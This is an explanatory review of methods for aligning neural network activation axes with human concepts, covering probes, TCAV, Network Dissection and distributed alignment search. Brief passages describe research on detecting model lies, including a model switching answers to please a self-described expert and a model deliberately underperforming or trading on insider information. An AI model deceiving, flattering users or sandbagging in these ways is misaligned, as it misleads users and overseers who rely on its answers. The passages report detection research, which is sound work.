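# Methods for Aligning Neural Network Activation Axes with Human-Defined Concepts

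## What it means for an axis to stand for a concept

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. A network that recognises dogs must represent the presence of a dog somewhere in those lists, but usually no single number does so. Over the past decade, researchers have developed methods that start from a concept people have chosen and named, then find or create a single coordinate inside the network that stands for it. A person can then read, and perhaps correct, what the network has registered about an input.

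### Vectors, axes and directions

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. A layer with 256 neurons produces 256 numbers, so every input becomes a point in a 256-dimensional activation space. An axis is one coordinate of that space. A direction is any arrow of length one in the space, whether or not it runs along an axis.

Two neurons are enough to show why the difference matters. The numbers here are invented:

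| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | New axis *u* | New axis *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, outdoors | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Dog, indoors | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| No dog, outdoors | 0 | −2 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| No dog, indoors | −2 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 |

Neither neuron alone indicates whether a photograph contains a dog. Neuron 1, for example, is 0 for both a dog on a sofa and an empty street. But the sum of the two neurons is positive for both dog photographs and negative for the other two, so the concept has a direction halfway between the two axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives *u* = (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2 and *v* = (neuron 2 − neuron 1)/√2, where *u* indicates whether there is a dog and *v* whether the scene is indoors. This change of basis preserves all lengths and angles, so only the coordinates of the four points change.

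In practice, a concept is defined by a set of labelled examples. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) collect a separate set of representative images for each concept and require those images to score higher on the concept's axis than other images do. The labels can come from a different dataset than the one used for the network's main task. The result therefore depends on which property the labels mark. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello, which researchers studied with linear probes (small classifiers trained on a frozen network's activations). The probes were only 62–75% accurate when trained to distinguish "black stone" from "white stone", but 99% accurate when trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone".

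### Why training leaves concepts off the axes

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error in its output, and that error does not depend on which axes a hidden layer uses. Suppose the next layer scores "dog" by adding neurons 1 and 2. After the rotation, it can multiply *u* by √2 instead and get the same score for every photograph. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the general case for two linear layers, which compute *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Inserting any rotation *O* after the first layer and its inverse before the second gives *W*₂*O*⁻¹*OW*₁*x*, which is the same function with different hidden values. Training therefore does not favor the right-hand columns of the table over the left-hand ones.

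Engineers use this freedom in full-sized language models. Most of these models are transformers, stacks of blocks that all read from and add to one running activation vector, the residual stream. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates that vector in LLaMA-2 models to spread out a few extreme values, which makes the numbers easier to store in 4 bits. The rotation is folded into the neighbouring weights, so the model's output stays the same before any rounding. The normalisation step between blocks is compatible with the rotation because it divides the vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. Each block also contains a nonlinear step, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the block's input weights cancel the rotation before that step and its output weights restore it afterwards.

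Inside the block, the choice of axes affects the result, because most networks apply a simple function to each neuron separately, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to the two neurons in the table turns both dogless photographs into (0, 0), so the empty street and the empty room can no longer be distinguished. Applying it to *u* and *v* instead gives (0, 0) and (0, 1.41), which are still distinct. No later rotation can turn one result into the other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*, meaning that something in the architecture makes the neuron axes special and may encourage features to line up with them.

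Brown and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated a layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze the result and retrained the later layers, but retraining could not undo the damage. When they repeated the procedure on successive layers, the error rose about as much as if they had left those layers at random weights. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that activations also cluster around the neuron axes. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a partial theoretical explanation. It considers two networks with no spare neurons that solve the same sufficiently hard task. If a linear map plus a constant shift carries one network's activations onto the other's at two successive layers, then the neurons at the earlier layer must match one to one, up to rescaling in the case of ReLU.

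Real networks have many spare neurons, though, and Brown and colleagues found that two networks trained from different random starts did not learn the same neurons. More importantly, a privileged axis need not correspond to anything people can name. Two networks that share a neuron nobody could describe would still satisfy the theorem.

### More concepts than axes

Concepts can fail to line up even with privileged axes, and one reason is *superposition*, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. (A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, named or not.) Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with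 the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because in a regular pentagon a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. The interference is tolerable when features rarely occur together, and a ReLU can filter out some of it. High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features than a plane, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers are restricted to reading them linearly. This limits axis labelling, since no rotation can give every feature its own axis, and at best a rotation can do so for a chosen few.

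All of this has assumed that a concept has a direction, which is known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. There are decent reasons for it. Networks consist mostly of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, the latitude and longitude of places and much else. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The weak version is hard to dispute and nearly impossible to refute. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

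The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat up to nine symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, stored each position at a different scale, so any direction cuts through several positions at once. In these networks, swapping a symbol by replacing a linear part of the state never worked, but swapping it at the right scale worked 83–87% of the time. Networks with 512 or more hidden units gave each position its own linear subspace, which suggests that networks store positions by scale when they have too few units for separate subspaces.

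In language models the known exceptions are milder. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the days of the week arranged in calendar order around a circle. The circle lies in a plane, so two axes can represent it, though one cannot. There is also reason to be cautious about giving up linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, such maps scored perfectly even on untrained language models with random weights.

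### Network Dissection

One can measure whether the neurons of a trained network match human concepts better than arbitrary directions do. Earlier work on image networks had found no difference. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found that neurons do match concepts better, and their procedure set the pattern for later work.

Network Dissection uses a collection of images in which people marked objects, parts, scenes, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, with colour labels added automatically. For each image, a unit in a convolutional layer (the usual kind in image networks) produces a coarse map of values, and the method counts the unit as "on" wherever the value is in the top 0.5% for that unit. For each concept, it then divides the area where the "on" and marked regions overlap by the area covered by either, with both areas summed over the dataset. A unit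 with a ratio above 0.04 counts as a detector for that concept. If a unit passes for several concepts, only the one with the highest ratio is kept. The layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

A ratio of 0.04 is a low threshold, though Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds produced the same ranking of networks. Among the units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels written by other people.

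The rotation test used a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise places. Applying a random rotation to the layer's output reduced the number of distinct concepts matched by its units by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer held the same information, since the rest of the network could undo the rotation and classify every image as before. The match between units and concepts was therefore a real property of the learned axes. Alignment needs its own measurements because this property can't be detected from accuracy.

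The same result is weaker in language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the residual stream of 12 models against properties such as grammaticality and the pleasantness of a word's meaning. For each property, they picked the best-correlated axis on one part of the data and scored it on the rest. Randomly rotating the axes lowered the average correlation by 0.018 to 0.054, depending on the kind of property. This small advantage for the native axes is a little surprising, because no function acts on the residual stream neuron by neuron, and Elhage and colleagues had listed it as having no privileged basis. The advantage grows during training, and de Varda and colleagues suspect it comes from Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately.

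Their other comparison matters more for aligning axes. In every model, a rotation learned for that purpose beat the native axes by a wide margin, and one rotation shared across all 16 language tests did about as well as a separate rotation for each. Much better axes therefore exist, but ordinary training does not produce them.

### Detection, exclusivity and use

A score like Network Dissection's answers one question about a unit, and people easily take it for an answer to three.

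*Detection* is how well the unit's value indicates whether the concept is present. *Exclusivity* is the degree to which the unit carries no information beyond its concept. In networks built around concept units, a lack of exclusivity is called leakage. *Use* is whether changing the unit changes the network's output as a change in the concept should. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish the formation of a representation, which runs from input to activations, from its use, which runs from activations to output. A probe tests only formation. In the table above, *u* detects dogs perfectly and, over those four photographs, reveals nothing about the setting. But if the next layer did not use *u*, changing it would not affect the output.

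A unit can detect a concept while also responding to other things. Bau and colleagues report that their procedure labelled one unit in a place-recognising AlexNet "crosswalk", while the human description was "horizontal lines". If the human description is right, the unit should also respond to blinds and staircases, and a high value means only that some sort of stripes are present. Responses away from crosswalks lower the overlap ratio, but the threshold is only 0.04, so a unit can have many such responses and still receive the label. Conversely, Chen and colleagues point out that information about a concept may sit in many units besides the one named after it, in which case editing the named unit leaves the other copies in place.

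For detection without use, the circle of weekdays provides a case. The unit here is an angle, the position around the circle. Engels and colleagues had noticed that phrases about early or late hours nudge a day towards its neighbour, as if the angle recorded the time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, confirmed the nudge in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. It is systematic but small, at most 6.3 degrees where neighbouring days stand 44 to 60 degrees apart. They then gave the model openings such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation along the circle towards the next day or the previous one. The predicted hour barely moved. A push of the same size along a different direction, the part of the late-minus-early difference that lies off the circle, shifted it by one to two hours. So the model does use the time of day, but it does not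 read it from the angle. (The angle does badly on exclusivity as well: "very rainy" moved it about as far as the clock times did.)

A subtler failure of use occurs when a network depends on a concept, but not in the way the concept's geometry suggests. The months also form a circle in Llama-3.1-8B, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model answers "what is six months after August?" by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, rather than by stepping six places around the circle. It then converts 14 to February in later layers. When they copied the intermediate result into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month.

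## Finding a concept's direction with a probe

The cheapest way to get an axis for a concept is to leave the network as it is and look for a direction that already tracks the concept. Researchers do this with a probe, in four steps:

1. Collect inputs with the concept and inputs without it, for example photographs with and without dogs.
2. Run each input through the network and record the activation vector *h* at one layer. In a language model this is usually the vector at the last token (a word or piece of a word), because that position can draw on all the text before it.
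3. Fit a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get *w*·*h* + *b*, and converts the sum into a probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels.
4. Divide the weight vector *w* by its length. The result is the concept's direction, and its product with *h* scores any new input for the concept.

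Rotating the activation space so that this direction becomes an axis then lets us read the concept from a single coordinate. Papers usually report a probe's quality as accuracy or AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen example with the concept a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A probe's score has to come from examples outside its training set, because a layer has so many dimensions that fitting the training examples proves little. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) fitted probes for 148 concepts in an image classifier, each on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. Every probe separated its training images perfectly. In such cases, many directions fit equally well, and which one the probe finds depends partly on the training algorithm.

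### Classifier weights and the difference in means

An even simpler method needs no training. It subtracts the average activation vector of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it. The result, called the mean difference (Δμ), is often close to the classifier's direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, it averaged 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

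The two recipes come apart when something other than the concept makes several neurons vary together. Suppose that a dog adds 2 to neuron 1, and that bright light adds 3 to both neurons (the numbers are again invented):

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) | Score along (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, bright | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Dog, dim | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
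| No dog, bright | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| No dog, dim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dog photographs average (3.5, 1.5) and the others (1.5, 1.5), so the mean difference is (2, 0), which points along neuron 1. This direction detects dogs poorly, because the dim photograph with a dog scores lower than the bright one without. The classifier with the widest margin subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, which cancels the effect of brightness and separates the two groups. It gives neuron 2 as much weight as neuron 1, even though neuron 2 alone holds no information about dogs.

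For changing the network, however, (1, 0) is better than (1, −1). Adding a multiple of (1, 0) to an activation changes it the same way a dog in the input does, while adding a multiple of (1, −1) also lowers neuron 2, which a dog doesn't affect that way.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two recipes with one formula:

*w*(λ) ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ

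Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together among examples with the same label, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ makes the formula give noisy directions little weight, as a classifier does. A very large λ makes Σ negligible, so the direction is almost the same as the mean difference. Setting λ to the average within-class variance of a neuron gives the direction (2, −1) in the example, which still separates the dogs from the rest.

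### Testing with concept activation vectors

A direction found in either way shows at most that the concept can be detected in the network's activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added an early test of whether the network uses the concept. They called the classifier's direction a *concept activation vector* (CAV) and the test TCAV, for "testing with CAVs".

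Take the question of whether stripes matter to an image network's "zebra" output. An analyst gathers striped pictures and random pictures, fits a classifier at some layer and takes its unit vector *v*. For a zebra photograph *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the activation vector at that layer and *g* the function by which the rest of the network turns it into a zebra score. The directional derivative is

*S*(*x*) = lim(ε→0) [*g*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *g*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*g*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

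If *S*(*x*) is positive, moving the photograph's activations slightly towards "striped" raises its zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, and any vector yields a score. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted the classifier many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures. They kept a concept only if a two-sided *t*-test showed that its scores differed significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test.

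They also tested the method on networks where they knew roughly whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated which of the two it had relied on. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched these results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time.

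TCAV is still a weak test of whether a network uses a concept. The score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so a concept that slightly raises every zebra score gets the same 100% as one that decides the answer. Each derivative also measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which may not predict much about the effect of removing the stripes altogether. The calculation also depends on *v* pointing in the right direction.

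### Weights are not patterns

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) raise this last objection in *Navigating Neural Space*. Following earlier work in brain imaging, they distinguish a classifier's weights, which are used to read a concept from the activations, from the pattern, which describes how the activations vary with the concept. To find the pattern, they predict each neuron's activation from the label rather than the label from the activations. For yes-or-no labels, the pattern is the difference between the mean activations of examples with the concept and those without it.

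Using classifier weights instead of a pattern vector can change a TCAV result. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which the model ignores the concept, so its sensitivity should be zero. The sensitivity measured with classifier weights varied with the angle of unrelated noise, while the sensitivity measured with the pattern vector stayed at zero.

They then inserted artificial concepts into real images, such as timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, and compared the activations with and without the timestamp to get the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, on three datasets, the pattern vector was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were, although the classifier separated the examples better. When they fine-tuned the skin-lesion network to stop relying on the timestamp, the share of its evidence that fell on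 the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% with the pattern vector, but only to between 54% and 60% with classifier weights. In another network, ResNet18, fine-tuning with any of the vectors made almost no difference.

Sadeghi and Becker ran the equivalent comparison on three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For detection, they measured AUROC on held-out statements and reviews. For steering, they added the direction to the activations and measured how far the model shifted towards true answers or positive words. Adding more of the direction always has a larger effect, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. Detection peaked near the compromise value of λ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21–64% of the mean difference's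 steering effect.

For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27–56% better. Most of that gain shrank or vanished when detection and steering used the same kind of text. The general finding held up better. Across layers, models and both concepts, the best steering direction was at the best detectors or further towards the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations.

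The mean difference does not always steer well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how a model resolves conflicting instructions and found that the mean difference was the best detector. However, steering along it had a success rate of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, whereas steering along the average of four classifier directions, one per type of conflict, reached 0.530. Finding out whether a direction steers therefore requires testing it.

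### Related concepts share directions

Related concepts pose another problem for anyone who wants axes for several concepts at once. Kim and colleagues noted that the vectors for such concepts, like brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. They addressed this with a relative vector, found by training the classifier on one concept against the other instead of against random pictures. This helps compare the two concepts but doesn't give either one its own axis.

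Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, make the vectors perpendicular. They use CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which beards, moustaches and neckties tend to occur together. Their training objective is

*L* = *L*(concept vectors) + α‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²

The first term trains each vector to fit its own concept. The rows of *C* are the unit-length concept vectors, so *CC*ᵀ contains their pairwise cosine similarities, and the second term penalises any that differ from zero. The weight α sets the trade-off between the two terms. At moderate values of α, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular with little loss of AUROC on average, although AUROC fell for "young" and rose for "pale skin". At very large values, AUROC collapsed.

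Erogullari and colleagues saw this effect when editing images. Adding the ordinary "necktie" vector inside an image generator also gave some faces a moustache or glasses. The perpendicular vector added the necktie with much less of this side effect.

The objective forces the right angles, though, so they are not evidence that the network stores the concepts separately. Perpendicular directions can also respond to the same thing, as neurons 1 and 2 in the table do when both activate more strongly in bright light. Concept whitening removes this kind of correlation as well. Chen and colleagues compared the purity of whitened axes with that of concept activation vectors.

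### What a high score can hide

A probe has parameters of its own, so it might learn the task instead of revealing what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that became standard. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help with such tags, so a probe must memorise them word by word. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control:

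| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer barely helped the probe on real tags but made it much more able to memorise, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

Control tasks can mislead, because low selectivity does not always mean that a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tried the random tags on a method that gets answers from the model with a prompt and that, by the paper's other tests, learns little itself. The method still scored 74%, so some of the accuracy on random tags may come from the representation.

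Researchers still compare probes against controls, which they adapt to the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined probes that predict which activations from a written-out chain of reasoning lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Because an activation's position in the chain partly predicts this outcome, the control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

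A control task does not reveal whether a probe relies on things that often appear with the concept instead of the concept itself. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how common this is in images. They trained a probe for a concept such as "horse" and collected images without horses that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second probe to detect those images, with no horses among its examples. When tested on real examples of each concept, these second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions found by the ordinary and second probes for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet". Much of what an ordinary probe detects is evidently the concept's usual surroundings, so its axis would fail on exclusivity even if the probe scored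 well.

In text, the equivalent worry is that the words alone are enough to predict the concept. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) suggests comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. In one experiment on small transformers, new data lowered a probe's score (the share of variance explained) from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had barely moved, so the probe recovered about 80% of the available range both times. Garg also revisited four well-known claims that language models represent geography, an Othello board, truth and the demographics of their users. Some held up against a floor computed from the text, while for others the text itself largely explained the probe's score.

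### Data unlike the training data

If a probe has found the concept itself rather than features that accompany it in the training data, it should work on new kinds of examples. Researchers have tested this most heavily for truthfulness, and the early results were discouraging. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that a probe trained on one popular set of questions scored near chance on some others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared seven datasets and found that their truthfulness directions were largely perpendicular and did not transfer from one dataset to another.

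In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account, based mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote true and false statements of four kinds (definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction), about 1,200 of each, and took 4,000 ethical examples from an existing dataset. They also built two sets of lies. In the first, the model answered a science question one way, then switched when a user claiming expertise preferred another answer. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

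Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and the probes for the five kinds of truth worked well on one another's data. They scored about 0.55 on both sets of lies, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonesty set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false ones above true ones. Yet a single probe trained on all the data did well on every kind, so a common direction exists.

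That result seems to contradict *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, which found that training on a mixture of tasks did not fix the problem. But Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of every kind of lie they tested it on. Its success shows that one direction can detect all of them, but not that anyone could have found that direction without examples of the new kind of lie.

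The angle between two probes can also be misleading, because probes with perpendicular weight vectors can give similar scores on real data. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. Weighting the similarity by the covariance of the test data, which discounts directions in which activations hardly vary, raised this to 98%.

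*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found limits even within simple facts. The study trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer, these probes were nearly perfect on similar sentences, but up to the tenth layer they almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Even at layer 25, a probe trained on counting how many of two cities lie in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original.

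When a probe fails to transfer to new data, the model may not represent the information there, or may represent it along a different direction. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained their probes on statements altered by typos, unusual word order or translation, so a change in direction alone would not have hurt the probes' performance. The probes still separated true from false statements less well as the text grew less like ordinary training text. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether a model's answer was correct worked well when trained separately on each dataset, but transferred poorly between datasets. The two results are compatible because altering a sentence and changing the task are different kinds of novelty, and a better probe would help only with the second.

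One way to improve a probe is to restrict the directions it can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, limited deception probes to a few principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most. With the right components, these probes did almost as well on three new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Finding the right components is harder, and a language model that chose them by reading examples closed 78% of the gap on a test about insider trading but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance. Probes in deployed systems also face other shifts in their inputs, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they perform worse on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

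Even a direction that detects a concept everywhere may not affect the network's output. Garg traces this warning to work from 2021, and Ying and colleagues give a recent example. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along various truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured its preference for the right answer over a wrong one of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth mostly strengthened that preference, by 0.05 on average in log-probability, while the general direction weakened it by 0.07. The effects were small, and the questions were all factual, which favoured the specific directions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that a probe can detect, while only its components influence the model's behaviour.

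## Learning a rotation that isolates a chosen variable

A probe finds one direction for a concept, but researchers need a separate experiment to test whether the network uses that direction. They can instead learn a rotation of the whole layer that puts chosen concepts on chosen coordinates. Researchers first trained this rotation on labelled examples, much as they train probes. Later they trained it on how the network's output changes when a coordinate changes, so the training also tests whether the network uses that coordinate.

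### Rotated word embeddings

The earliest of these rotations worked on word embeddings, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that represent words and are learned from the contexts in which the words appear. *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (Rothe, Ebert and Schütze, 2016) introduced a method called Densifier and used it to rotate English embeddings so that coordinate 1 gave a word's sentiment, coordinate 11 its concreteness and coordinate 21 its frequency. The choice of positions was arbitrary.

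Training starts from a list of words labelled, for example, positive or negative. Let *u*(*w*) be the sentiment coordinate of word *w* after the rotation *Q*. Densifier adjusts *Q* to minimise

−α Σ |*u*(*v*) − *u*(*w*)| (pairs with different labels) + (1 − α) Σ |*u*(*v*) − *u*(*w*)| (pairs with the same label)

The first term pushes positive and negative words apart on the chosen coordinate, and the second pulls words with the same label together. Each training step slightly distorts *Q*, so it no longer preserves lengths and angles. The method therefore factors *Q* as *USV*ᵀ, where *S* holds the amounts of stretching, and replaces it with *UV*ᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

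On the sentiment axis learned from Twitter embeddings, "#blessed" and "#happy" were among the ten most positive words, although the labelled list contained no hashtags. In English news embeddings, the rank correlation with held-out labels was 0.62 for both sentiment and concreteness. For frequency it was only 0.36, even though the test words overlapped with the training words. A rotation can only isolate information that is already in the embedding, and Rothe and colleagues suggest that embeddings mainly record context, which a rare word can share with a common one.

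*Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) later replaced the gradual training with a formula that gives the answer directly, and reported that the formula is more robust. Both methods search only for coordinates that match the labels and don't test how changing a coordinate would affect a network's behavior.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, put that test at the centre of the training. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from a guess about how a network solves its task, written as a small algorithm with named variables between input and output. It then looks for coordinates that behave like those variables:

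1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. Pick two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source. The algorithm's answer is the target.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both activation vectors.
4. In the base's rotated vector, replace the variable's coordinates with those of the source. Rotate the result back and let the remaining layers compute an output.
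5. Compare this output with the target, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer.

Only the rotation changes during training. The network itself stays frozen, whereas concept whitening makes a rotation part of the layer. If *R* is the rotation and *D* a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to be swapped and a 0 elsewhere, step 4 produces the activation vector

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Rh*(base) + *DRh*(source)]

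An *interchange intervention* replaces part of the network's activations on one input with values from another input. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂", where each input is 0 for false or 1 for true. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

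*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂  *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The output is true if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8 is above 0, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and checks whether both are true. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the first variable's value with its value from the source gives the algorithm two true values, so its answer is true.

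| Hidden values | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base, with *h*₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base, with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Swapping *h*₁ fails because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs, so *h*₁ carries only part of the change in *x*₁. Undoing the 20-degree rotation gives coordinates that equal *x*₁ and *x*₂. Swapping the first coordinate then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and rotating back gives the correct hidden values for (1, 1).

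This example has 16 possible pairs of base and source, and swapping *h*₁ gives the wrong answer for only this pair. The unrotated unit therefore already has an IIA of 94%. Axes that are 20 degrees off can still score high, at least when most swaps would not change the answer anyway.

### Two perfect scores

Geiger and colleagues found rotations with an IIA of 100% on two harder tasks, but interpreted the two results differently. Both figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs.

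In the first task, a small network receives four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. It must answer "true" if both pairs match (*w* = *x* and *y* = *z*) or if neither does. The proposed algorithm computes *w* = *x* and *y* = *z* separately and then compares the results. DAS found both variables in the network's first layer. A brute-force search over groups of unrotated neurons reached only 60%. By the third layer, even the learned rotation performed close to chance.

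The second task used BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car, but if people aren't playing sitars, they may still be playing other instruments. The algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first sentence's word implies the second's, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS found coordinates for both variables in the ninth layer.

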